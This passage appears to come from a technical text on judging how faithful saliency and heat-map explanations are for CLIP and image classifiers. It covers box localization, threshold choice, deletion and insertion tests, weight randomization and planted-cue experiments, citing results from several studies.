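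Upsampled maps also score better as explanations, mostly because they highlight less of the picture. Couairon and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a transformer classifier and rated the maps with a combined measure, which rose from 61.7 with bilinear enlargement to 73.3 with their upsampler. The measure is the harmonic mean of three components: how little confidence the classifier loses when it sees only the highlighted region, how consistent the map is, and how little of the picture it highlights. The loss of confidence barely changed, from 19.0% to 17.4%, while the smaller highlighted area alone would have raised the combined score to about 72. In 30.9% of pictures, up from 18.5%, the classifier was more confident when it saw only the highlighted region than when it saw the whole picture, so the sharper maps may have left out some distracting surroundings.

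Before ReLU, a class activation map is a weighted sum of features, so if the channel weights stay the same, an upsampler makes each pixel of the sharpened map an average of coarse map values. If every cell under the word is more than half apple skin, no average of those cells can isolate the encoder's response to the letters. The sharpened map could trace the word's edge neatly even if the score depended mainly on the surrounding skin.

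## Comparing maps with human annotations

The most common test of a heat map compares it with a box or outline that a person drew around the named object. Many annotated photographs are available, and the comparison gives a single localization score, which makes it easy to rank methods. But the score depends on how the program turns the map into a box, and a map can match the object well without showing which regions the encoder used.

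### Turning a map into a box

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Rescale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
2. Choose a threshold τ and keep the pixels whose values are at least τ.
3. Draw the tightest box around the largest connected region of these pixels.
4. Divide the area that this box shares with the human-drawn box by the total area that the two boxes cover. This ratio is the intersection over union, or simply the overlap.
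5. Count the picture as a success if the overlap reaches a set level, usually 0.5.

Box accuracy is the share of successes. The overlap threshold is stricter than it sounds, because two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an intersection over union of only one third.

The threshold used to turn a map into a box can decide whether the map counts as correct. Suppose a square object is six cells wide, and the map is brightest at the object's center and fades outwards. A threshold of 0.2 might produce a square box eight cells wide, with an overlap (intersection over union) of 36/64, or 0.56. A threshold of 0.5 might produce one four cells wide, with an overlap of 16/36, or 0.44. If a correct box needs an overlap of at least 0.5, the map passes only at the lower threshold.

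Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, studied this effect in ordinary classifiers. They compared the original class activation map with five later methods, most of which hide parts of the picture or its features during training so that the map covers more of the object. For one photograph of a duck, the best threshold was 0.15 for the original method and 0.25 and 0.35 for two of the later ones, with overlaps of 0.73, 0.86 and 0.66. The map that needed the highest threshold therefore gave the worst box. Many papers had used a fixed threshold, often 0.2, which favors methods whose best threshold is close to that value. Choe and colleagues instead used the best threshold for each method and allowed every method the same number of annotated pictures for tuning. The most successful later method then beat the original by an average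 of only 0.2 percentage points.

Finding the best threshold requires human-drawn boxes, which a new picture does not have. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the extended version of the study, found that these annotations were more useful for training a model than for choosing a threshold. A simple model trained on ten annotated pictures per class scored 65.6% on ImageNet, compared with 62.4% for class activation maps, so training on a few annotations is a better option for someone who only wants to find objects.

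Scoring each map as pass or fail at a fixed overlap threshold also discards information. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that very different overlaps can receive the same score, and recommends reporting the overlap itself as well. The extended study by Choe and colleagues averages accuracy over thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and uses the best-matching region instead of always using the largest.

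### CLIP maps and a blob in the center

Chen and colleagues ran the box test on CLIP, using the name of an object in the picture as the prompt. For COCO, they set the threshold with Otsu's method, which uses only the map to pick the value that best separates bright pixels from dark ones, and they required an overlap of 0.5. For ImageNet-v2, whose photographs mostly show one main object, they searched for the best threshold and averaged over the three pass marks. The two columns below are therefore not comparable. All results are for the convolutional encoder RN50x16 unless the table lists a transformer.

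| Method | ImageNet-v2 (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.90 | 11.59 |
| RISE | 41.39 | 7.26 |
| LayerCAM | 43.70 | 9.19 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 44.15 | 9.68 |
| Attention relevance propagation (ViT-B/32) | 47.79 | 12.82 |
| GroupCAM | 50.85 | 13.06 |
| gScoreCAM | 56.61 | 20.83 |
| ScoreCAM | 57.78 | 20.43 |

RISE hides random parts of the image and records the resulting scores, while GroupCAM tests channels in groups. Even the two best methods missed about four out of five objects on COCO.

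The ImageNet-v2 column is easier to judge against a baseline map that uses no information about the picture or the model. Choe and colleagues used a blob that is brightest in the middle of every picture and fades equally in all directions. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) builds it as exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²), where x and y are distances from the center and σ sets the width. The choice of σ matters a little because programs try only a fixed list of thresholds. If they could try every threshold, σ would make no difference, since a blob of any width could be turned into a centered square of any size.

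Chen and colleagues compare their results with a score of 52.5% for this blob, which they took from Choe and colleagues. The comparison is inexact because that score comes from other ImageNet photographs and uses only the 0.5 pass mark. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* reports 48.9% for the blob on those other photographs, averaged over the three pass marks. GroupCAM scores between these two figures. Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, RISE and attention relevance propagation score below both, and Grad-CAM is at least ten points below both. The blob does well because the main object in these photographs is usually near the middle. It would presumably do worse on COCO, where objects vary much more in size and position.

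Chen and colleagues traced Grad-CAM's poor result to its channel weights. They measured each channel's overlap with the human-drawn box around the object and averaged the overlaps using each method's weights. The average was 0.038 with equal weights, 0.039 with Grad-CAM's positive weights and 0.094 with gScoreCAM's. Grad-CAM therefore barely favored channels that outline the object. The best single channel had an overlap of 0.76, compared with 0.145 for a random one. But a channel that outlines the object well may have little effect on the similarity score, and finding it by overlap requires the human-drawn box.

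The ranking of methods also depends on the images and the encoder. ScoreCAM tends to highlight large areas and did better on large objects, while gScoreCAM did better on small ones and in crowded scenes. With a smaller CLIP ResNet encoder, gScoreCAM's ImageNet-v2 score rose slightly to 58.76%, but GroupCAM's fell from 50.85% to 22.77%.

### Contrast between object and background

Li and colleagues introduced a measure that needs no threshold when they presented CLIP Surgery in 2023. They rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and subtract its average outside the human-drawn outline from its average inside. The result, in percentage points, runs from −100 to +100, and a negative value means that the background is brighter than the object. They compared several methods on VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs, using CLIP's ViT-B/16:

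| Map | Contrast | Overlap with the outline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw patch similarity | −19.86 | 17.36 |
| Grad-CAM | −14.51 | 17.90 |
| Attention relevance propagation | +6.76 | 30.64 |
| Reversed patch similarity | +18.51 | 37.36 |
| CLIP Surgery | +41.64 | 55.78 |

Contrast needs no threshold but is sensitive to stray spots. In a map of 100 cells where the object's 20 cells are all 1 and the rest are 0, the contrast is 100. If one background cell becomes five times as bright as the object, rescaling reduces the object's cells to 0.2 and the contrast drops to about 19. A threshold of 0.2 would still select the whole object and one background cell, for an overlap of 95%.

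The reversed map, which Li and colleagues suggested in 2022 as a quick fix, is a more serious problem for both measures. Subtracting the raw map from 1 flips the sign of the contrast, so the reported figure on ResNet-50 went from −27.88 to +27.88. The reversed map contains the same information about CLIP as the raw one, yet on ViT-B/16 it beat attention relevance propagation, even though that method uses gradients of CLIP's actual score. Blurring can also raise a localization score without adding information. In the extended study of ordinary classifiers by Choe and colleagues, heavier blurring improved object localization for two kinds of gradient map, up to a point.

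CLIP Surgery does more than reverse the map. On another dataset, PASCAL Context, its changes to the layers moved the contrast from −16.73 to +31.15. The gain is not evidence about the encoder either, because CLIP's own predictions did not change and the sign of the contrast depended on how Li and colleagues drew the map.

### Paintings and human rankings

Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, tested seven methods on paintings, whereas CLIP's training data is mostly photographs. The paintings come from two datasets, IconArt and ArtDL, which have boxes around saints, angels, beards and objects such as ointment jars. Schneider used the best threshold for each method and ran all of them on RN50x16 except LeGrad, which ran on ViT-B/32. The table shows box accuracy in percent at an overlap of 0.3, with IconArt's results split by object size.

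| Method | IconArt, all | Small | Medium | Large | ArtDL, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 28.8 | 8.6 | 24.5 | 66.2 | 52.3 |
| LeGrad | 27.2 | 8.5 | 25.9 | 64.4 | 43.8 |
| ScoreCAM | 24.1 | 4.3 | 22.6 | 62.3 | 35.6 |
| gScoreCAM | 23.4 | 6.8 | 23.6 | 60.2 | 38.2 |
| LayerCAM | 17.8 | 4.2 | 17.7 | 46.9 | 24.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.8 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 44.3 | 24.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.9 | 6.7 | 21.5 | 25.1 | 26.8 |

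Object size affects localization far more than the choice among the top four methods does. Small objects, defined as those covering less than 1% of the picture (about one and a half cells of RN50x16's grid), make up 46% of the annotated objects in IconArt and 19% in ArtDL, which helps explain why every method did better on ArtDL. At the stricter overlap threshold of 0.5, CLIP Surgery found 2.2% of IconArt's small objects and 40.7% of its large ones.

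Large objects are also easier to hit by chance. If an object's box fills at least 30% of the image, a box around the whole image passes an overlap threshold of 0.3. Scoring a blob placed at the image center, separately for each object size, would show how much of the 66.2% comes from this effect.

Grad-CAM performed about as well as several of the other methods on small and medium objects but much worse on large ones. Its maps tend to highlight less of the picture, so the boxes drawn from them may be too small. If CLIP recognized a saint by the face, a map highlighting only the face would be accurate but would still not match an annotated box around the whole figure.

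Schneider also asked 33 people, mostly with basic knowledge of art history, to judge the maps. They saw seven artworks with two prompts each, marked the regions they considered relevant to the prompt, and ranked the seven maps by how well they matched those regions. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest, and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM ranked lowest. Schneider used statistical estimates to fill in some incomplete rankings.

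Agreement between participants varied with the prompt. Schneider measured it with Kendall's W, which is 0 if the rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. It was 0.83 for "flower" in a Monet, 0.71 for "snake" and 0.62 for "left foot", but low for "lustful" and "Sphinx".

Annotations can be wrong even when participants largely agree. The "left foot" picture, Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*, contains three left feet: Oedipus's, the Sphinx's in shadow, and a severed one at the lower edge. Participants mostly marked only the most prominent one. A map that highlighted all three could show more accurately which regions CLIP used and still rank lower. In a Botticelli painting, many participants also marked two other women as the Virgin Mary.

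The participants compared the maps with their own markings, so the study measured plausibility by design. Schneider warns that a legible map can be deceptive, but also takes incoherent maps for "thief" in a crucifixion scene as a sign that CLIP has no transferable concept of a thief. That conclusion assumes the maps are faithful, but their incoherence could also result from methods that fail to show what CLIP encodes.

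### Why a faithful map can score badly

A human-drawn box records where the object is, not what the encoder used. Choe and colleagues proved that even perfect knowledge of the evidence can fail to recover the object. They treat a picture as a set of patches and give each patch a value equal to the true probability that a picture containing it has the label "duck". In their example, the values are:

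| Patch | Probability of "duck" | Part of the duck? |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | Yes |
| Body | 0.7 | Yes |
| Water | 0.4 | No |
| Feet | 0.3 | Yes |
| Dirt | 0.1 | No |

Any threshold low enough to keep the duck's feet also keeps the water. In general, a threshold can separate the object from the background only if every part of the object predicts the label at least as well as every part of the background. Choe and colleagues suggest adding training pictures that show water without ducks. This would improve the map by changing what the classifier learns.

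Choosing methods by their overlap with human annotations can favor maps that hide shortcuts. Suppose an encoder recognizes boats by the boat itself in 70 out of 100 pictures and by the water in the other 30. A method that faithfully shows what the encoder used would match the annotated box in roughly 70 pictures. A method that outlines whatever the prompt names would match it in all 100 and score higher, but its maps would hide the encoder's reliance on water in 30 of them.

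Written words raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues present a RISE map of a COCO photograph as an example of a noisy map. It covers both some suitcases and the printed word "baggage". But CLIP can respond to written words, so the word may well have affected the score. If it did, the map correctly included the word, but the method would still score lower on the box test for it.

A model may also need only part of an object to classify it. Choe and colleagues tested bird species classifiers with randomly chosen settings, and about two thirds produced maps that did worse than the center blob. They suspect that the classifiers relied only on parts of the birds, since every training picture contained a bird and the rest of the bird did not help to tell the species apart.

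There is some direct evidence that the maps that overlap most with human annotations are not always the most faithful to the model. Draelos and Carin tested two ordinary classifiers for which the true contributions were known, and their exact maps overlapped slightly less with the human outlines than Grad-CAM's inexact maps did. For CLIP, Zhao and colleagues give an example with the prompt "A dog is playing with frisbee". CLIP Surgery and MaskCLIP, which both compare patches with text, located the named things but scored lower than Grad-ECLIP in tests that deleted and inserted pixels. This example is a single picture chosen by Zhao and colleagues, who developed Grad-ECLIP.

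Low overlap is hard to interpret too. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, trained ordinary classifiers to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The best classifiers ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87% of the time. For each map, Cedro and Chlebus took as many of the brightest pixels as the expert's outline contained and measured the share that lay inside it. For Grad-CAM, this share was between 0.9% and 2.4%, depending on the classifier. The outlines covered 1.4% of the image on average, so randomly chosen pixels would do about as well.

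Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the classifiers may have used cues outside the outlines, or that the outlines were too small for a fair test. The maps may also have been wrong. All three explanations fit the same overlap, so a doctor cannot use the overlap to decide whether to distrust the classifier, the map or the test.

### When low overlap is a warning

Overlap with human annotations is still a somewhat useful check. If an encoder reliably recognizes an object in many settings, the object itself is probably one of its main cues, since the backgrounds vary more. A faithful map for a prompt naming that object should then highlight it fairly often, though sometimes only in part or along with its surroundings.

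By this standard, Grad-CAM's 38.90% on ImageNet-v2 is hard to defend. Two other results make it less likely that CLIP relies on backgrounds or small parts of objects so often that a faithful map would do worse than a blob. ScoreCAM, which also uses CLIP's own scores, reached 57.78% with the same encoder, and class activation maps for ordinary classifiers reached 62.4% on the photographs where the blob got 48.9%. Another reason to doubt Grad-CAM here is that its average map for this encoder was negative everywhere before ReLU. Relying on such maps for a CLIP ResNet requires separate evidence that they are faithful.

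This expectation applies only when the prompt names something in the picture. The photo of the apple labelled "iPod" contains no iPod to draw a box around, so an object benchmark has no correct answer for the prompt "iPod". A method could do well on every dataset in this section even if nobody had checked what its maps show when CLIP responds to a written word.

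## Masking tests and randomization tests

Masking tests rank pixels by their heat-map values, change them in that order and measure how the model's output changes. They need no human-drawn boxes, so they work even for the prompt "iPod" on a photo that contains no iPod. Randomization tests change the model's weights instead and check whether the map changes too.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test hides pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked. The output should fall quickly if it depends on those pixels. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Both tests are usually summarized by the area under the curve, which is the output averaged over all the steps. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

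Suppose two maps rank the pixels of an apple photo differently, and the curve tracks the probability of "apple" among many prompts:

| Share of pixels hidden | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Each step contributes its width times the average of the heights at its two ends. For map A, the area is

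0.2 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.025) = 0.24.

For map B it is 0.53, so map A better identified pixels that the probability depends on. Only the order of the pixels counts, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

### Scores on CLIP and SigLIP

Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on CLIP's ViT-B/16 with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They changed 0.5% of the pixels at each step and measured how often CLIP still picked the right class out of 1,000. The table shows the areas under the resulting accuracy curves for maps of the correct class. It also shows two localization scores from 12,419 photographs with human-drawn outlines. One measures how much the map overlaps the outline, and the other measures how often the map's highest point lies inside it. M2IB uses optimization to find a compressed version of the image features that still matches the text.

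| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Overlap | Peak inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | 14.7% | 26.4% |
| Attention relevance propagation | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 8.9% | 47.1% |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 24.8% | 40.4% |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 34.7% | 57.6% |
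| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 28.7% | 89.0% |

The overlap and masking-test rankings only partly agree. CLIP Surgery has the best overlap but is clearly behind Grad-ECLIP on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that its maps give nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletion steps often miss the most important pixels. Attention relevance propagation has the worst overlap of the six methods but beats M2IB and Grad-CAM on both masking tests.

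CLIP Surgery did much worse when Zhao and colleagues measured how well CLIP matched COCO photographs to full captions. When CLIP had to find the right caption for a photograph, deleting pixels in CLIP Surgery's order reduced CLIP's performance less than deleting them in any other method's order, including that of raw attention maps, which ignore the caption.

A map can have a negative difference in the table without being worse than a random one. Zhao and colleagues stopped after 100 steps, with half of the pixels changed, so the deletion images always show at least half of the picture and the insertion images at most half. A random order, which they did not include for comparison, would therefore probably give a negative difference too. Their significance tests are also weaker than they look, because the tests compare two curves step by step, and neighbouring steps share almost all their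 pixels.

Bousselham and colleagues used a more symmetrical design on OpenCLIP models. They hid up to 90% of each ImageNet photograph, once starting with the highest-ranked regions and once with the lowest-ranked. Hiding the lowest-ranked regions first produces the same images as an insertion test, in reverse order, if both tests fill the hidden regions the same way. A random ranking should score about equally in both directions, so it can serve as a baseline. The results below are for the ViT-B/16. Localization was measured by overlap at annotated points in a different set of photographs, OpenImagesV7. TextSpan adds up how strongly features from different layers point in the prompt's direction, without using gradients.

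| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 20.2 | 47.0 | 0.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.9 | 45.3 | 8.7 |
| Attention relevance propagation | 17.7 | 49.3 | 5.9 |
| TextSpan | 14.3 | 52.8 | 9.4 |
| LeGrad | 14.0 | 52.3 | 48.4 |

LeGrad and TextSpan score almost the same on masking, but LeGrad's localization score is five times as high. Much of that gap may come from the threshold, since Bousselham and colleagues rescaled each map and thresholded it at 0.5. On ImageNet photographs, LeGrad led TextSpan by 58.7 to 40.3 on overlap at this threshold, but only by 82.5 to 81.4 on average precision, which depends on how the pixels are ranked rather than on a single threshold. TextSpan seems to rank pixels about as well as LeGrad but to distribute its values differently.

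With SigLIP, the masking and localization tests ranked two methods in opposite orders. In the masking test, which hid the highest-ranked regions first, attention relevance propagation did much better than Grad-CAM, scoring 21.2 against 33.5 (lower is better). In the localization test, Grad-CAM did better, scoring 7.0 against 1.9.

Grad-CAM did worst on the largest OpenCLIP model, ViT-bigG/14. Accuracy averaged 56.3% when the highest-ranked regions were hidden first and 41.0% when the lowest-ranked were hidden first. Hiding the supposedly important regions did less harm than hiding the supposedly unimportant ones, so a random ranking would have been better. Neither a low localization score nor a reliance on background can explain that result.

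### What else a mask changes

Masking removes information, but it also produces an image unlike anything the encoder saw in training, which may itself affect the output. For example, covering the paper label on the apple with a black rectangle hides the word, but a small black rectangle looks a little like an iPod. The score for "iPod" might therefore barely fall, even if the word had contributed to the original score.

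*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured the effect of the fill on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. It used 116 test scans and four ways of removing patches. The black and white fills were 10 standard deviations below and above the average brightness, well outside the range of the real scans. The third fill used the darkest value in each scan, and the fourth method left the pixels unchanged but blocked the model's attention to the patch. The table shows deletion areas for the model's confidence, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers.

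| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black fill, every method scores about the same as a random order. The scores are all close to one third, the average confidence of a model that guesses among three classes, so the black patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were. Blocking attention separates the methods far better, with a gap of 0.176 between the best methods and a random order, compared with 0.009 for black fill.

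In Poolpol and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap ranks when the fill changes, but by less than the uncertainty in their scores, and HiResCAM trails both with every fill. This is weaker evidence than their conclusion requires, which is that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. Elisha and colleagues also found consistent trends on ordinary classifiers when they replaced black with blur, noise and other fills. The fill clearly affects how much a test can detect, and without a random baseline, readers could not tell if a test had detected nothing.

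The MRI study also shows how much a map benefits from class information. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes and used the size of the gradients instead of ReLU, its deletion area with blocked attention rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for plain attention from the last layer. Comparisons between Grad-CAM and maps that don't use the prompt therefore partly measure the benefit of class information.

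Poolpol and colleagues say that the size of the masked pieces and the choice of class whose confidence is tracked can also matter, although they tested neither. Piece size matters because masking with a fine map scatters holes across the image, while masking with a coarse one removes whole regions. Scattered holes disturb edges and textures everywhere, which can lower the output even if the map found nothing important. This may be one reason different methods did better on deletion and insertion in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a crop-disease classifier. SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, had the better (lower) deletion area, at 0.294 to Grad-CAM's 0.393, but Grad-CAM had the better (higher) insertion area, at 0.783 to 0.759.

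A test should measure the output that the map explains. In the dog and wolf example, a map that ranks the body first does well if the test measures the "dog" score, but not if it measures accuracy, because "dog" still scores higher than "wolf" with the body hidden. Both studies of CLIP measured accuracy, although Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP explain a single similarity score. Measuring accuracy favors maps that happen to highlight differences between classes.

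### Retraining and more natural fills

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to address the problem of unfamiliar images when testing ordinary classifiers. The test removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls compared with removing random pixels. Because the new model was trained on images with the same fill, a drop in accuracy should come from lost information. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several popular methods did about as well as random rankings.

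Retraining, however, measures what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels, and the original model may have used different ones. If "iPod" appears both on the apple's label and on a box behind it, a new model can learn to read the box after the label is removed. Accuracy would then stay high even if the original model had relied entirely on the label and the map had correctly highlighted it. Masking with a map that outlines the object in every picture could also cause a large drop in accuracy without showing what the original model used. Retraining CLIP itself on 400 million altered pairs would be extremely expensive, so researchers who apply ROAR to CLIP's maps train smaller classifiers instead.

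ROAD keeps the original model and replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the hole blends into its surroundings. This removes the black areas, but the image may still look unnatural, especially when the hole is large. Blocking attention also avoids false colours, but it works only in transformers, and an encoder trained on complete images has never processed one with patches missing.

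Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. For a contrastive encoder, the most informative masking result would be a large difference between masking regions in the order the map ranks them and masking them in random order, measured on the similarity score that the map is supposed to explain. The difference would also need to persist when the masked regions are filled in several different ways.

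### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomization test in 2018 to catch maps that depend on the picture and hardly at all on the model. An edge detector, for example, produces a neat outline of a bird without knowing anything about the classifier. The main version of the test has four steps:

1. Compute the map with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
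3. Measure how similar the two maps are, often with the rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
4. Continue backwards, one layer or block at a time, until the whole network is random.

A second version of the randomization test trains a model on shuffled labels, and its maps should then no longer highlight what distinguishes the real classes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test, because its maps changed greatly as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights. When they instead made maps by multiplying gradients by pixel values, the outline of the bird in the image stayed visible throughout the randomization.

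*FedXCrop* repeated the test in 2026 on a convolutional classifier that recognizes 38 kinds of healthy and diseased leaves with 99.4% accuracy. The table shows the average rank correlation with the original map:

| Randomized part | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier layer and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The above and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
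| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because randomizing the layer that distinguishes diseases barely changed its maps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that SmoothGrad passes, although its map turned into a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. The two accounts are compatible if one looks at different stages of the test, since SmoothGrad's correlation in *FedXCrop* also dropped by the end, to 0.26. The test has no agreed cutoff for passing, and the *FedXCrop* result is based on only 40 images of apple leaves, all with a similar layout.

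The measured similarity between maps before and after randomization also depends on the maps' resolution and the similarity measure. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that coarse maps, including Grad-CAM's, stay structurally more similar after randomization because of their low resolution. In a test on a transformer classifier, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomizing the classification layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Some failures are too large for resolution or the choice of measure to explain. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of the image classifier VGG16, and maps from the SplitLRP method kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

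A method can pass the randomization test without explaining the model's predictions. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the model's weights and draw the resulting noise over the image. Its map would change completely whenever a weight changed, so it would pass, but the map would explain nothing. Grad-CAM also passed, yet it highlighted a part of the image that could not affect the output of the altered classifier used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

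A faithful method can fail a randomization test. If a photo shows a bird on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the bird, and faithful maps of the two would look alike. A moderate correlation between the maps is therefore hard to interpret. A correlation of 1.00 after the final layers are randomized is much stronger evidence that the method is unfaithful, unless those layers made no difference to which regions mattered.

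### Randomizing a contrastive encoder

All the randomization results above come from ordinary classifiers, so they do not show that any method passes on CLIP or SigLIP. Bousselham and colleagues report a "sanity check" in the supplement to *LeGrad*, but it uses a benchmark of artificial birds and does not randomize any weights.

A contrastive vision-language model has two encoders whose weights can be randomized. Randomizing the image encoder works as it does for a classifier. Randomizing the text encoder changes the prompt's vector but not the image features, so it tests whether a map depends on the prompt. Raw attention maps would automatically fail this second test because they don't use the prompt.

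CLIP Surgery would fail a randomization test that randomized only the query and key weights in CLIP's last block. Its map for a single prompt does not depend on those weights, so the correlation between the maps before and after randomization would be exactly 1.

Changing the prompt is a simpler version of the text test. *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple gradient maps for CLIP, which show the gradient of the similarity score at each pixel, look largely random and hardly change with the prompt. This finding comes from looking at example maps, not from measuring a correlation.

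### Noisy methods or a noisy model?

Gong and colleagues wanted to find out whether changing CLIP itself would produce better maps. They fine-tuned only the image encoder, on ImageNet photographs without labels or captions. For each picture x, their program searches for a small alteration δ that makes the following as large as possible:

½ ‖f(x + δ) − v‖² − h(δ),

where f is the new encoder's output averaged over slight random noise, v is the image vector from the original CLIP, and h is a penalty that keeps the alteration small. Training then adjusts the encoder to make this worst case as small as possible, so that tiny changes to a picture no longer move its vector much. Gong and colleagues show that this kind of training approximately penalizes the gradients of the similarity score at the pixels, which are what a simple gradient map displays.

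They compared maps from the same methods before and after fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/16:

| Map | Peak inside the object, before | After | Overlap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 25.8% | 71.2% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 51.0% | 74.0% | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.6% | 87.4% | 25.7% | 28.0% |

The same formulas gave cleaner maps with a different encoder, so at least part of the noise came from the original model. Its score reacts erratically to tiny changes in the pixels, and a simple gradient map accurately reflects this. Grad-CAM's maps were unstable for the same reason. When Gong and colleagues added random noise too faint for people to see, the similarity between the maps made before and after fell to 71–91% for the original CLIP, depending on the noise strength, but stayed above 98% for the fine-tuned one.

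The choice of method matters as much as fine-tuning. Grad-ECLIP found the object in 86.6% of pictures with the original encoder and barely improved after fine-tuning. Small differences in how researchers apply the same method can have a larger effect than fine-tuning. On the same photographs and with the same type of encoder, Zhao and colleagues found Grad-CAM's peak inside the object in 18.5% of pictures, compared with 51.0% here.

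Gong and colleagues take the noisy maps as a sign that the original CLIP relies on patterns people cannot recognize, and say that the fine-tuned model uses more understandable features. The small gain for Grad-ECLIP casts doubt on this interpretation. If CLIP had moved from relying on backgrounds to relying on objects, Grad-ECLIP's maps would probably have changed more, although the method uses only the last attention layer and could miss the shift. The fine-tuning may mainly have smoothed the score's response to tiny changes while leaving the important regions much the same.

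Their ROAR results do not settle the question either. Removing the highest-ranked pixels from three sets of photographs lowered the accuracy of newly trained networks faster when the maps came from the fine-tuned encoder. This suggests the new maps are better at finding pixels useful for the task, but they come from a different model and may highlight pixels that the original CLIP did not use.

The improvement also depends on which score the maps are made for. Gong and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of the image encoder and made maps for the classifier's outputs instead of for prompts. Simple gradients still improved from 27.8% to 65.8%, but Grad-CAM only rose from 33.3% to 33.6%.

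Fine-tuning changed CLIP's predictions as well as its maps. For the larger ViT-L/14, average accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet fell from 73.0% to 61.0% at the main training strength and to 70.1% at the weakest. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 18.6% at the main strength and to 31.6% at the weakest. Someone who wants to know why a search engine's CLIP matched an apple to "iPod" cannot find out by mapping a fine-tuned copy, because the copy may respond to the label differently.

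## Experiments with a planted cue

Researchers run masking and randomization tests without knowing what the model responds to. In a planted-cue experiment, they create a known dependence by adding something artificial to the training pictures, such as a watermark on one class, and training a model that comes to rely on it. They then check whether heat maps reveal that reliance. Ordinary photographs don't allow this check, because nobody knows how far a model trained on them relies on, for example, a boat rather than the water around it.

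### Making sure the model uses the cue

The usual experiment has five steps:

1. Add a cue to the training pictures of one class.
2. Train one model on these pictures, and a control model on pictures where the cue is absent or equally common in every class.
3. Add the cue to new pictures, or remove it, and measure how the predictions change.
4. Make heat maps of both models for pictures with and without the cue.
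5. Compare the maps with the known location of the cue.

Step 3 matters because a model may ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes classifiers trained on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. Even when the caption always named the right class, the network recognized cabs mainly by the picture, and it still did well without the captions. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) avoids this problem by reassigning labels so that the original content predicts them less well and the model needs a planted watermark to reach high accuracy.

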